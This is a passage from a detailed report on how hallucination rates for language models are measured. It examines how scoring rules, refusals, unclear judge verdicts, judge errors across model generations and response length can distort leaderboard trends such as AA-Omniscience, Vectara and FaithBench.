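
### When newer models add more that is true

If newer models add more correct background, as the results of Maynez and colleagues suggest they might, a strict score can rise while summaries become more truthful. Take 1,000 summaries from each of two invented generations:

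| Generation | With false content | With true additions only | Strict rate | Rate for false content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 20 | 8% | 6% |
| Newer | 40 | 60 | 10% | 4% |

The strict rate can also fall when the number of summaries with false content does not. Suppose a developer trains its next model to keep to the source. Summaries with only true additions fall from 50 per 1,000 to 10, while summaries with false content stay at 50. The strict rate drops from 10% to 6%, which looks like a large reduction in hallucination.

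A law firm that wants its summaries to contain only what is in the contracts has good reason to count every addition. For that firm, the fall from 10% to 6% is progress. The fall is misleading only if someone cites it as evidence that the newer models are more truthful.

Publishing separate rates for correct and incorrect additions would help, but a judge given only the article can't produce them because it can't distinguish a correct "2016" from an incorrect "2015". Human annotators also need outside knowledge to make this distinction. In a pilot run, FaithBench's annotators struggled with passages on European sports because they didn't know the terms, and Bao and colleagues removed passages like these. If newer models add more obscure facts, annotators who can't confirm them may label true additions as unwanted.

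### What happens to a refusal

A model can also change its rate by answering less often. The effect depends on what the evaluator divides by. Let *c*, *p* and *i* be the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and *a* the number of abstentions. Suppose two models each answer 200 of 1,000 questions incorrectly. Model A answers 700 correctly and declines 100, while Model B answers 200 correctly and declines 600.

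| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | 20% | 20% |
| Drop them | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 22.2% | 50% |
| Count them as failures | (*i* + *a*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | 30% | 80% |
| Divide wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 66.7% | 25% |

Model A is better under two of these rules, equal under one and far worse under the last. Vectara excludes refusals and counts consistent summaries instead of correct answers, so its rate is the share of the summaries a model writes that are hallucinated. FACTS Grounding comes closer to counting refusals as failures, since it disqualifies answers that evade the request. AA-Omniscience uses the last rule.

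Dropping refusals favours a model that declines the articles it would have got wrong. Readers can use Vectara's answer rate to work out how large this effect could be. The model in the earlier example had a hallucination rate of 5% and declined 131 articles. If it had summarized those too, its rate over the whole collection would have been between 4.9%, with no further hallucinations, and 6.6%, with 131 more. For a model with the same 5% rate but an answer rate of 80%, the range would be 4% to 24%. Two generations with the same hallucination rate but very different answer rates may therefore differ greatly in how often they would hallucinate over the whole collection, and a chart of hallucination rates alone would not show the difference.

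### How AA-Omniscience defines its rate

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argued in *AA-Omniscience* that most tests encourage models to guess, because a guess may earn a mark and an admission of ignorance never does. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs a test that penalises wrong guesses. The first version had short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if confident. A grading model then sorts each answer into one of four classes. If the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

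The headline score is the Omniscience Index:

Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above 0. The hallucination rate is a separate figure, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give a fully correct answer. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Google's model and warned that this was not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Stanford HAI's range of 22% to 94% is on the same scale.

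Real models differ as sharply as Models A and B. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43 at its highest effort setting. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested MiniCPM5-2B, a small model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. It attempted only 29% of the questions and got 8% of all the questions right. Its index was −12, so it got about 20% wrong. The table adds xAI's Grok 4, which shared the highest accuracy when the test opened in November 2025. Several of the figures are calculated from the published ones, and the third column leaves out partially correct answers.

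| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 71% | 22% |

Between Grok 4 and Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell from 39% of all questions to 24%, yet the hallucination rate rose from 64% to about 73%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, and that second group shrank faster, from 61% of all questions to a third. A reader who took the rate for the frequency of false answers would wrongly conclude that they had become more common. The gain in accuracy also matters for summaries, because a model that can recall more facts has more true background to add.

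MiniCPM5-2B has the lowest rate of the three, although most of the answers it gives are wrong. The smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model on the September page, at 1%. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the model declines the vast majority of questions. Its index of −1 and rate of 1% together mean that it answered almost nothing correctly.

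Jackson and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem. A model that declined every question would have an index of 0, which would have placed fourth in their first round. They thought such cases were rare, since no model had attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. MiniCPM5-2B is now well below that. Abstaining also helps a model's score on the company's overall Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in that index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Of MiniCPM5-2B's 15 points overall, about 3.9 came from its low hallucination rate and 0.8 from its accuracy.

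There is still a case for the formula. Someone who asks a question beyond a model's knowledge wants to know whether it will decline to answer, and the share of all questions answered wrongly depends on both that tendency and how much the model knows. The hallucination rate also doesn't depend on how many easy questions the model gets right. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. If the evaluator removes 300 of the correctly answered questions, wrong answers rise from 20% of the total to 28.6%, but the hallucination rate stays at 50%.

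Hallucination rates are a weak basis for comparing models because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Grok 4's rate includes many questions that Fable 5.1 can answer, while Fable 5.1's rate covers mostly harder ones. On the same questions, Fable 5.1 may guess more often than Grok 4 or just as often. To find out, an evaluator could compare the two models on the questions that both failed to answer correctly.

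### AA-Omniscience in 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis also replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version. Most models scored lower on the new version, but the index of Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46, so no single adjustment would convert old scores into new ones. The company also changed the grading model twice during the year, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and then, in August, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

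Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from autumn 2026 lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%. Carbon also has the highest index, 54, which implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. The top index in the first round was 4.8, and neither the new questions nor a new grader seems likely to explain so large a gap. Argon's 4% is harder to interpret. Argon is not among the top three on the index, where third place scores 46, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is low partly because it declines or gives partial answers to questions that Carbon answers in full.

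The lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard is a poor measure of change over time. It was 17% earlier in 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 first. It was 1% in September because of MiniCPM5-1B, and 4% after the change of version.

### Verdicts that are neither yes nor no

All these formulas assume that the judge reaches a clear verdict. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* examined what happens when it doesn't. Five models answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and a judge model scored the 3,950 responses. The overall hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on how the scoring rule treated abstentions, policy refusals and unclear verdicts.

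The unclear verdicts seem to account for almost all of that range. The judge returned an unclear verdict on 22.4% of the responses, and adding that to 8.9% gives 31.3%. The high figure therefore appears to include every unclear response as a hallucination, and the low figure none of them.

Three annotators read 100 of the unclear responses and found that 77% were hallucinations the judge had missed. If the same share holds for all the unclear cases, the overall rate is 26.1%. The study calls this the ground truth, which is too strong because the figure extrapolates from 100 responses and assumes all the judge's clear verdicts are correct. The figure still suggests that the strict rule came closer to the true rate on this test.

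The judge also gave unclear verdicts on 34% of the responses from Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, but on only 12.5% of those from Claude Sonnet. Across two judges and three scoring rules, Llama 70B's rate ranged from 9.8% to 43.8% and GPT-4o's from 7.2% to 27.8%. The gap between the two models was 2.6 points at the low ends of their ranges and 16 points at the high ends. The ranking of the five models changed five times over the six combinations of judge and rule.

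If a newer generation answers more directly, the judge may mark fewer of its responses as unclear, and the trend will then depend on how unclear responses are scored. Suppose 26% of responses are hallucinated in both generations. For the older one, the judge clearly flags 9% of responses as hallucinations and marks another 22% as unclear, of which 17 percentage points are real hallucinations. For the newer one, it clearly flags 18% and marks 10% as unclear, of which 8 points are real. The reported rate doubles from 9% to 18% if unclear responses are allowed to pass, but falls from 31% to 28% if they are counted as hallucinations.

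### Mentioning an error and making one

A judge may also flag a false statement that the writer never endorsed. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding because of this. The earlier paper reported that the hallucination rate in teams of three AI agents rose from 49.2% to 65.8% when every agent could see the others' messages, and concluded that errors were spreading from one agent to the next.

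The outputs from those runs no longer exist, so Rodrigues examined a later version of the experiment with a similar result. A planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a holiday, and the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. The judge, GPT-4o mini, received six true facts about the trip and was told to flag any statement incompatible with them. The hallucination rate rose from 28.9% without messages to 55.4% with them. However, if the planner wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona, the judge could flag the sentence for mentioning Lisbon, even though the planner had caught the mistake.

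Three judge models from different companies then relabelled the six facts in 1,832 outputs. They distinguished wrong values that an agent asserted as its own from wrong values that it attributed to someone else. The change in all mentions of wrong values is the sum of the changes in these two, and for the comparison above it came to

19.96 points = −2.08 points asserted + 22.04 points attributed

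The 95% interval for the change in asserted errors was −4.6 to +0.4 points, so there was no clear sign in the outputs that errors had spread. Of 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and one gave the correct destination.

Nearly all the extra flags fell in the condition where agents saw each other's messages, because agents that never see those messages have little opportunity to quote them. The extra flags would have cancelled out in the comparison only if the original judge had flagged such reports equally often in both conditions. More trials would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A more capable judge would not have helped either, because Rodrigues reproduced the original effect with the three new judges when counting every mention.

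The correction is provisional. Language models assigned its labels, no human has checked them yet, and the main result comes from only ten trials with shared messages. When Llama models played the agents, 2 of 40 teammate messages did assert the wrong destination. In a later set of trials with two judges, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree and rose by 1.6 points if one was enough. The agents were also instructed to point out discrepancies, which probably made reports of errors more common.

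The same bias would affect comparisons between model generations if newer models more often quoted a claim to dispute it. Rodrigues notes that a model writing alone seldom mentions a claim without asserting it, so the bias probably affects summary leaderboards less than tests that score the messages of agents working in teams.

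## Whether judges agree with people equally well on older and newer models

Even with a fixed definition of hallucination, a judge may detect hallucinations better in some models' text than in others'. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal et al., 2022) tested this for summarizers from before ChatGPT, using summaries that people had already labelled. The paper reports balanced accuracy without separate error rates, so its results can't establish that a judge is invariant, but they show whether judges got worse as the summarizers improved.

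### Three generations of news summarizers

Tang and colleagues' benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine collections of labelled summaries. The articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM) or from XSum, the BBC collection used for the "Zac Goldwin" summary. They sorted the summarizers into three groups. The oldest are mostly neural networks from before the Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. The middle group contains early Transformers such as BERTSum and GPT-2. The newest are BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were pretrained on large amounts of text and then tuned for summarizing.

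Nine judges scored the summaries. DAE checks the grammatical links in a summary one by one, the two SummaC judges compare its sentences with those of the article, and QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers. The other four are prompts for ChatGPT. ZS asks for a yes or no, CoT asks for reasoning first, DA asks for a score from 0 to 100, and Star asks for one to five stars. These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

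| Judge | CNN/DM: oldest | Middle | Newest | XSum: oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT-ZS | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
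| ChatGPT-CoT | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT-DA | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-Star | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

On CNN/DM, every judge was less accurate on the newest group of summarizers than on the oldest. Tang and colleagues put the average drop at about 10 points, though a plain average of the nine rows gives 12.8. ChatGPT-DA fell from 71.0% to 48.0%, which is no better than guessing. Tang and colleagues explain that the oldest summarizers made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves, while the newer ones made subtler errors. The oldest group also wrote 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries, so a single accuracy figure for the whole collection would mostly reflect how well judges do on obsolete models.

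XSum doesn't show the same decline. Six of the eight judges with figures for all three groups did better on the newest summaries than on the oldest, and all four ChatGPT prompts did best on the middle group. The use of newer models alone therefore doesn't explain why the newer CNN/DM summaries were harder to judge.

The kind of error may explain some of the difference. Tang and colleagues distinguish extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in the article, from intrinsic errors, which misrepresent information that is. On CNN/DM, QAFactEval caught 79.1% of summaries with an extrinsic noun-phrase error but only 56.3% of those with an intrinsic one. On XSum, it caught fewer of the summaries with extrinsic errors (55.1%) than of those with intrinsic errors (66.8%). The share of extrinsic errors on CNN/DM fell slightly from the oldest models to the newest, which would make QAFactEval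 miss more errors overall. But even a 10-point fall would lower its sensitivity by only about 2 points, so most of its decline must have another cause.

Another possible cause is that different people labelled the different groups. One of the nine collections contains only old summarizers and another only new ones, and reported agreement among annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.81. The fairest comparisons are within a single collection. In FRANK, which uses the same labelling scheme for all three groups, ChatGPT-ZS fell from 69.4% on the oldest CNN/DM summaries to 51.9% on the newest, and QAFactEval fell from 77.3% to 54.7%. But in SummEval, ChatGPT-ZS rose from 73.5% to 78.3%. The newest group in FRANK consists of a single model, BART, so its result may reflect BART itself more than its generation.

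The human labels are also imperfect. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two collections had labelled differently, and decided those cases themselves. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports a later check in which people labelled 25 AggreFact summaries of CNN/DM articles sentence by sentence and found a mixture of faithful and unfaithful sentences in 28% of them. Five language-model judges found such a mixture in only 14% on average, apparently because they missed small local errors. Twenty-five summaries are too few for a precise estimate, but a judge that misses small errors will do worse as large errors disappear.

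### A separate threshold for each generation

Most of the nine judges return a number, so a cut-off is needed to decide which summaries count as hallucinated. The judges' scores are on different scales, and the best cut-off also varies with the text. Tang and colleagues therefore used part of the labelled data to choose a cut-off for every judge, collection and generation, and measured accuracy on the rest.

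Tang and colleagues' plot of average cut-offs shows that every judge had a higher cut-off on CNN/DM than on XSum in all three generations. XSum summaries condense and rephrase more, so even the consistent ones receive low scores. CNN/DM summaries stay closer to the article's wording, so a small departure may indicate an error. A single cut-off for both would either pass too many bad CNN/DM summaries or flag too many good XSum ones. This is a difference between two styles of summary, and Tang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about generations. But if a new generation of models rephrases more freely than the last, a leaderboard with a fixed threshold of 0.5 could have the same problem.

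The drop on CNN/DM appeared even though each generation had its own cut-off, which no leaderboard provides. ChatGPT-ZS and ChatGPT-CoT, which answer yes or no and need no cut-off, also declined, by 8.1 and 17.0 points. The exact figures are less certain, because they changed when Tang and colleagues pooled the newest CNN/DM summaries and gave each judge one cut-off. ChatGPT-DA rose from 48.0% to 53.7%, and QuestEval from 63.7% to 70.2%. ChatGPT-ZS fell from 66.2% to 56.3%. It uses no cut-off, so pooling alone moved its score by about as much as the average difference between generations.

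A fall in balanced accuracy also leaves open which way the published rate will move. Suppose 10% of summaries are hallucinated in both generations, and the judge starts with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%:

| Generation and judge's errors | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Newer, more misses | 60% | 80% | 70% | 24% |
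| Newer, more false alarms | 80% | 60% | 70% | 44% |
| Newer, more misses and fewer false alarms | 65% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

The same 10-point loss of accuracy can make the newer models look slightly better or much worse. In the last row, balanced accuracy doesn't change, but the published rate falls by more than half. AggreFact therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a judge makes equal errors across generations, but it can't be used to correct a trend.

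### From T5 to GPT-4o

Tamber and colleagues compared judges on summaries by AggreFact's newest group of models, which are now old, and on three later collections. RAGTruth has summaries by models from 2023 such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. TofuEval has meeting summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo and open models of the same period. FaithBench has summaries by models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the judges, measured on whole summaries except in the second row. The judges GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B all used the same prompt, with an instruction to reason before answering.

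| Judge | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

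Between the first two columns, the summarizers changed from tuned models such as T5 to chat models, a larger design change than most leaderboard readers compare. Among the judges, the open version of HHEM lost 12 points, although Vectara had used RAGTruth's training data to build it. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a trained classifier with 7 billion parameters, hardly changed, and GPT-4o gained almost 5 points.

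A trained classifier may be more sensitive to unfamiliar text. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on several kinds of writing task and found that trained ones often did well on material like their training data but much worse on other material, while prompted models that reason were more consistent. It compared tasks rather than model generations, but text from a new generation is also unfamiliar to a classifier trained on text from the last one. Bespoke-MiniCheck shows that not every trained classifier has this problem.

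On FaithBench, every judge in the table does badly on whole summaries. HHEM falls to 52.6%, close to guessing, but reaches 66.7% when the same summaries are checked claim by claim, only 6.5 points below its result on AggreFact. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from applying HHEM to a whole summary at once, so the whole-summary score alone doesn't show that it can't judge models from 2024.

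### Newer models or harder examples

Bao and colleagues selected the summaries in FaithBench for disagreement among five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, so they aren't a random sample of what models wrote in 2024. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for challenging summaries.

Selecting for disagreement lowers accuracy even if nothing else changes. Take five imaginary judges who are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They split three to two on about a quarter of all summaries. In 80% of those splits the majority is right, and in the other 20% it is wrong. A judge's average accuracy on the split cases is therefore

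0.8 × 3/5 + 0.2 × 2/5 = 56%

These judges would fall from 80% to 56% on the selected summaries, even though neither they nor the summarizers had changed. That drop is close to those in the table, so a fall of 20 or 25 points on FaithBench is not by itself evidence that judges handle newer models worse.

Bespoke-MiniCheck and o3-mini were not used in the selection, yet they scored 23 and 12 points lower than on TofuEval. The selection could still have lowered their scores if their mistakes overlapped with those of the other five judges, and judges do tend to make mistakes on the same confusing passages. Some of the articles were written to trick models, for example by combining facts about two people in the same profession. The two judges' lower scores could reflect difficult articles, subtler errors by newer models, or both.

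Two experiments would separate these explanations. People could label the same ten models' summaries of randomly chosen articles, which would remove the effect of selection. Or BART and T5 could summarize FaithBench's 75 articles, so that old and new models were tested on equally difficult articles. Existing comparisons across datasets do neither. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers build such datasets, argues more generally that how a benchmark is built determines which errors it contains, and so limits what a detector's score on it can show.

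### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues raised accuracy on FaithBench with FaithJudge, which shows the judge other models' annotated summaries of the same article. Annotators marked each suspect passage, identified the relevant part of the article and recorded how serious the error was. In the test, FaithJudge gave the judge nine annotated summaries and had it assess the tenth.

With examples, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% using o3-mini, 79.5% using GPT-4o and 77.5% using Llama 3.3 70B. Without examples, o3-mini scored 63.3% to 68.8%. Adding examples mainly improved sensitivity, while specificity fell slightly, so the notes seem to show the judge where to look for errors. The 84.0% excludes disputed and harmless additions. When those were counted as hallucinations, on a slightly smaller set of articles, the figure was 77.6%.

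FaithJudge's ranking of the models is also closer to the human ranking. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from people, while Vectara's leaderboard, scored by HHEM, ordered 16 differently. This gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for Vectara's leaderboard, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

The comparison was uneven, however, because FaithJudge ranked the models on the articles that people had labelled, while Vectara's board used its full collection. The board's inversion count is also unstable. In Bao and colleagues' earlier rankings of the same ten models, the board had only 6 inversions when all three labels counted as hallucinations. They pooled the annotators' labels differently, and the board may have changed between the two papers.

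FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than people had labelled as unwanted. It could be more lenient with those three models, but equal error rates across all models would produce the same result. A judge with FaithJudge's overall sensitivity (81.3%) and specificity (86.7%) understates any hallucination rate above about 42%. If a model truly hallucinated in 70% of these summaries, the judge would flag about 61%. Readers could check whether FaithJudge's error rates differ for the three models if Tamber and colleagues published its errors for each model.

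FaithJudge's main weakness is that its examples become outdated. They come from 2024 models and, for its other tasks, from 2023 models. Testing it on one of ten models from the same period, using notes on the other nine, measures how well the notes transfer between models that probably make similar errors on an article. A later model may make an error that none of the examples contains, while the examples direct the judge towards other errors. If the judge misses more errors as a result, the newer model will look better than it is.

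On 72 FaithBench articles, FaithJudge flagged 32 summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the annotated models, and 18 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later one. If the judge's overall error rates hold for GPT-3.5-Turbo, that model's true hallucination rate was about 46%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro to have the same true rate, the judge's sensitivity would have had to fall from 81% to about 39%, assuming its specificity stayed the same. A drop that large seems unlikely, so Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did hallucinate less. A smaller drop could still account for part of the gap, and only new annotations of the later models' summaries would show how much.

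### What agreement figures leave out

Developers usually support a judge with one figure, the share of cases in which it agreed with people. This figure can be high even when the judge misses most of the cases that people rejected. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people and two judge models decided whether 130 text readouts from a coding model were faithful. GPT-5 agreed with the people on 93.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 96.2%. People rejected only eight readouts, of which GPT-5 rejected one and Claude rejected six. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.69 for Claude.

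A judge's rate of agreement with people can also rise over time when the judge hasn't improved. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% agrees with people on 89% of summaries if 40% of them are hallucinated, and on 94% if only 5% are. A company that validated this judge again for each new generation could report steadily rising agreement because its newer models hallucinated less, since the judge makes more mistakes on hallucinated summaries than on others.

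*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) found that choosing judges by plain accuracy or F1 can lead to picking ones that distort real differences between models, and it recommends balanced accuracy instead. But as the table of published rates showed, a judge can have the same balanced accuracy on two model generations with very different mixtures of misses and false alarms. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1, with an interval, for each candidate. This measure has the same limitation, because the two error rates can move in opposite directions and leave it unchanged.

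A rank correlation can also be high when a judge is poor at classifying individual summaries. Using the ranks in Bao and colleagues' paper, the correlation between Vectara's board and the human count of unwanted hallucinations was 0.90. Yet on the same benchmark, HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of only 51.4% when Bao and colleagues grouped questionable content with unwanted hallucinations. Both results are possible because the board covers many easier articles, and errors on single summaries partly cancel out when a model has hundreds of summaries. Rankings also omit the size of the differences between models, which is needed to measure a trend.

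In an experiment from September 2026, a judge that agreed reasonably well with people still produced a false finding. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stray from a source more often when it contradicts facts they learned in training. Nine open-weight models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, and others were made false by swapping names or dates. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the real date, 1620.

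Two judges scored the same sentences for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the false lists 0.177 points lower than the true ones, and Kimi K3 scored them 0.049 lower. DeepSeek's score was within one point of the human score on 80.9% of the 540 sentences that people had checked, but a reader couldn't tell from that figure that its gap between true and false lists was more than three times Kimi's. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, fell from 0.555 on those sentences to 0.350 on 108 new ones. Kochelka and colleagues had adjusted the prompt using DeepSeek and the first set, so the lower figure better reflects its accuracy.

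Even Kimi, with a steady kappa of 0.71, was biased toward sentences from true lists. It scored them 0.35 points higher than people did, but scored sentences from false lists only 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect it was supposed to measure. If the two groups were newer and older models instead of true and false lists, the same judge would pass a normal validation and still create a spurious trend.

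### Human checks on models from 2025 and 2026

Recent judges agree with people more often than the older ones in AggreFact. *DocScope* (2026) reports kappas from 0.77 to 0.88 for current judges of factual consistency, with Qwen3.6-Plus ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and a human annotator labeled open-weight models' answers to geographic questions. They agreed on 91.6% of the answers when the only labels were acceptable and wrong, a kappa of 0.74. With finer labels, Claude chose the more severe label in 65% of the disagreements. These are overall figures for one set of models, so they don't show whether the judge would be equally severe with an older set.

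In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) give enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. They took claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video and asked three judges whether the video's transcript and description supported each one. One annotator checked 101 of the claims and found 46 unsupported. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

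| Judge | Unsupported claims caught | Sensitivity | Supported claims flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 of 46 | 100% | 5 of 55 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 of 46 | 98% | 5 of 55 | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 of 46 | 85% | 3 of 55 | 95% |

A second annotator, who checked a different sample of 102 claims, agreed with the judges less often. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted, mostly because it was stricter about exaggeration, and Grok accepted 14 that the annotator rejected. Across all 11,943 claims, judges marked between 3.7% and 18.7% as unsupported, depending on how strict they were.

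Gemini 3 Flash's perfect score is also partly due to the sampling. The researchers drew about half the claims from those it had flagged and half from those it had passed, although it passed far more than half overall. Finding no hallucinations among 50 passed claims is compatible with up to about 6% of all passed claims being hallucinations. If the model flags 5% of all claims, a 6% rate would mean it missed more hallucinations than it caught, and its sensitivity over the whole collection could be as low as 44%. Its specificity would still be over 99%, because false alarms would be only a small part of the flagged 5%.

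In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered one fact in each of a set of passages, had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions from the altered text, and then used the same three models to check the answers against the original. All three judges caught the planted error most often in Gemini's answers, at 83% to 91%, compared with 78% to 86% in GPT-5.4's. How often judges catch errors can therefore differ by several points between models from the same period.

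False alarms seemed to vary even more. Under the automatic labels, 78% to 80% of the judges' flags on Grok's answers were correct, compared with 89% to 94% on GPT-5.4's. Grok refused to answer or called the evidence insufficient in about a quarter of cases, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4. The judges flagged 35% of such responses, and these flags counted as false alarms because the responses were automatically labeled free of the planted error. When people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms of all kinds, they found other real errors, wrong labels and unclear cases, but no actual false alarms. Without that review, a difference in how often the two models declined to answer would have looked like a difference in the judges' specificity.

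A detector's accuracy on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on hallucinations that a model had produced on request, but only 66% to 69% on ones that arose naturally. Their new dataset has careful human labels, up to six per response, but the responses come from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed model from 2024. Labelling takes so long that the models in a new benchmark may be two years old when it appears, while a leaderboard applies its judge to a new model within days.

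That delay matters more if candidates improve faster than the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to mark one another's answers on a set of standard tests. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, because it marked right answers wrong when it lacked the knowledge to recognise them. An ageing judge would then understate progress. A judge given the source article depends less on its own knowledge, so the effect on summary leaderboards may be small, but nobody appears to have measured it there.

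## How length, style and kinship with the judge shift a score

Human labels can show that a judge makes more errors on one model's text than on another's, but not why. The cause may be the length of the responses, their wording, or a relationship between the candidate and the judge, and all of these can change from one model generation to the next. Length needs particular care because it has two effects. Longer responses make more claims, so they really do contain more errors. A judge may also be biased by length, giving a long response a different verdict from an equally truthful short one.

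### Why longer responses contain more errors

Suppose each claim in a response has a 1% chance of being unsupported, and errors are independent of one another. The chance that a response with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose a leaderboard counts a response as hallucinated when any claim in it is unsupported. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a model that writes 10 claims per response will have a hallucination rate of 9.6%, and a model that writes 30 will have a rate of 26.0%, which is 2.7 times as high.

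The gap depends on how errors cluster. If they always came in pairs, the two rates would be 4.9% and 14.0%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured the clustering in GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into single facts, checked these against Wikipedia, and used Google results to check any that Wikipedia didn't support. An error made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no clear effect on later facts. When they planted an error in the first sentence, 91.2% of the facts in the rest of the biography were correct, compared with 90.8% without it.

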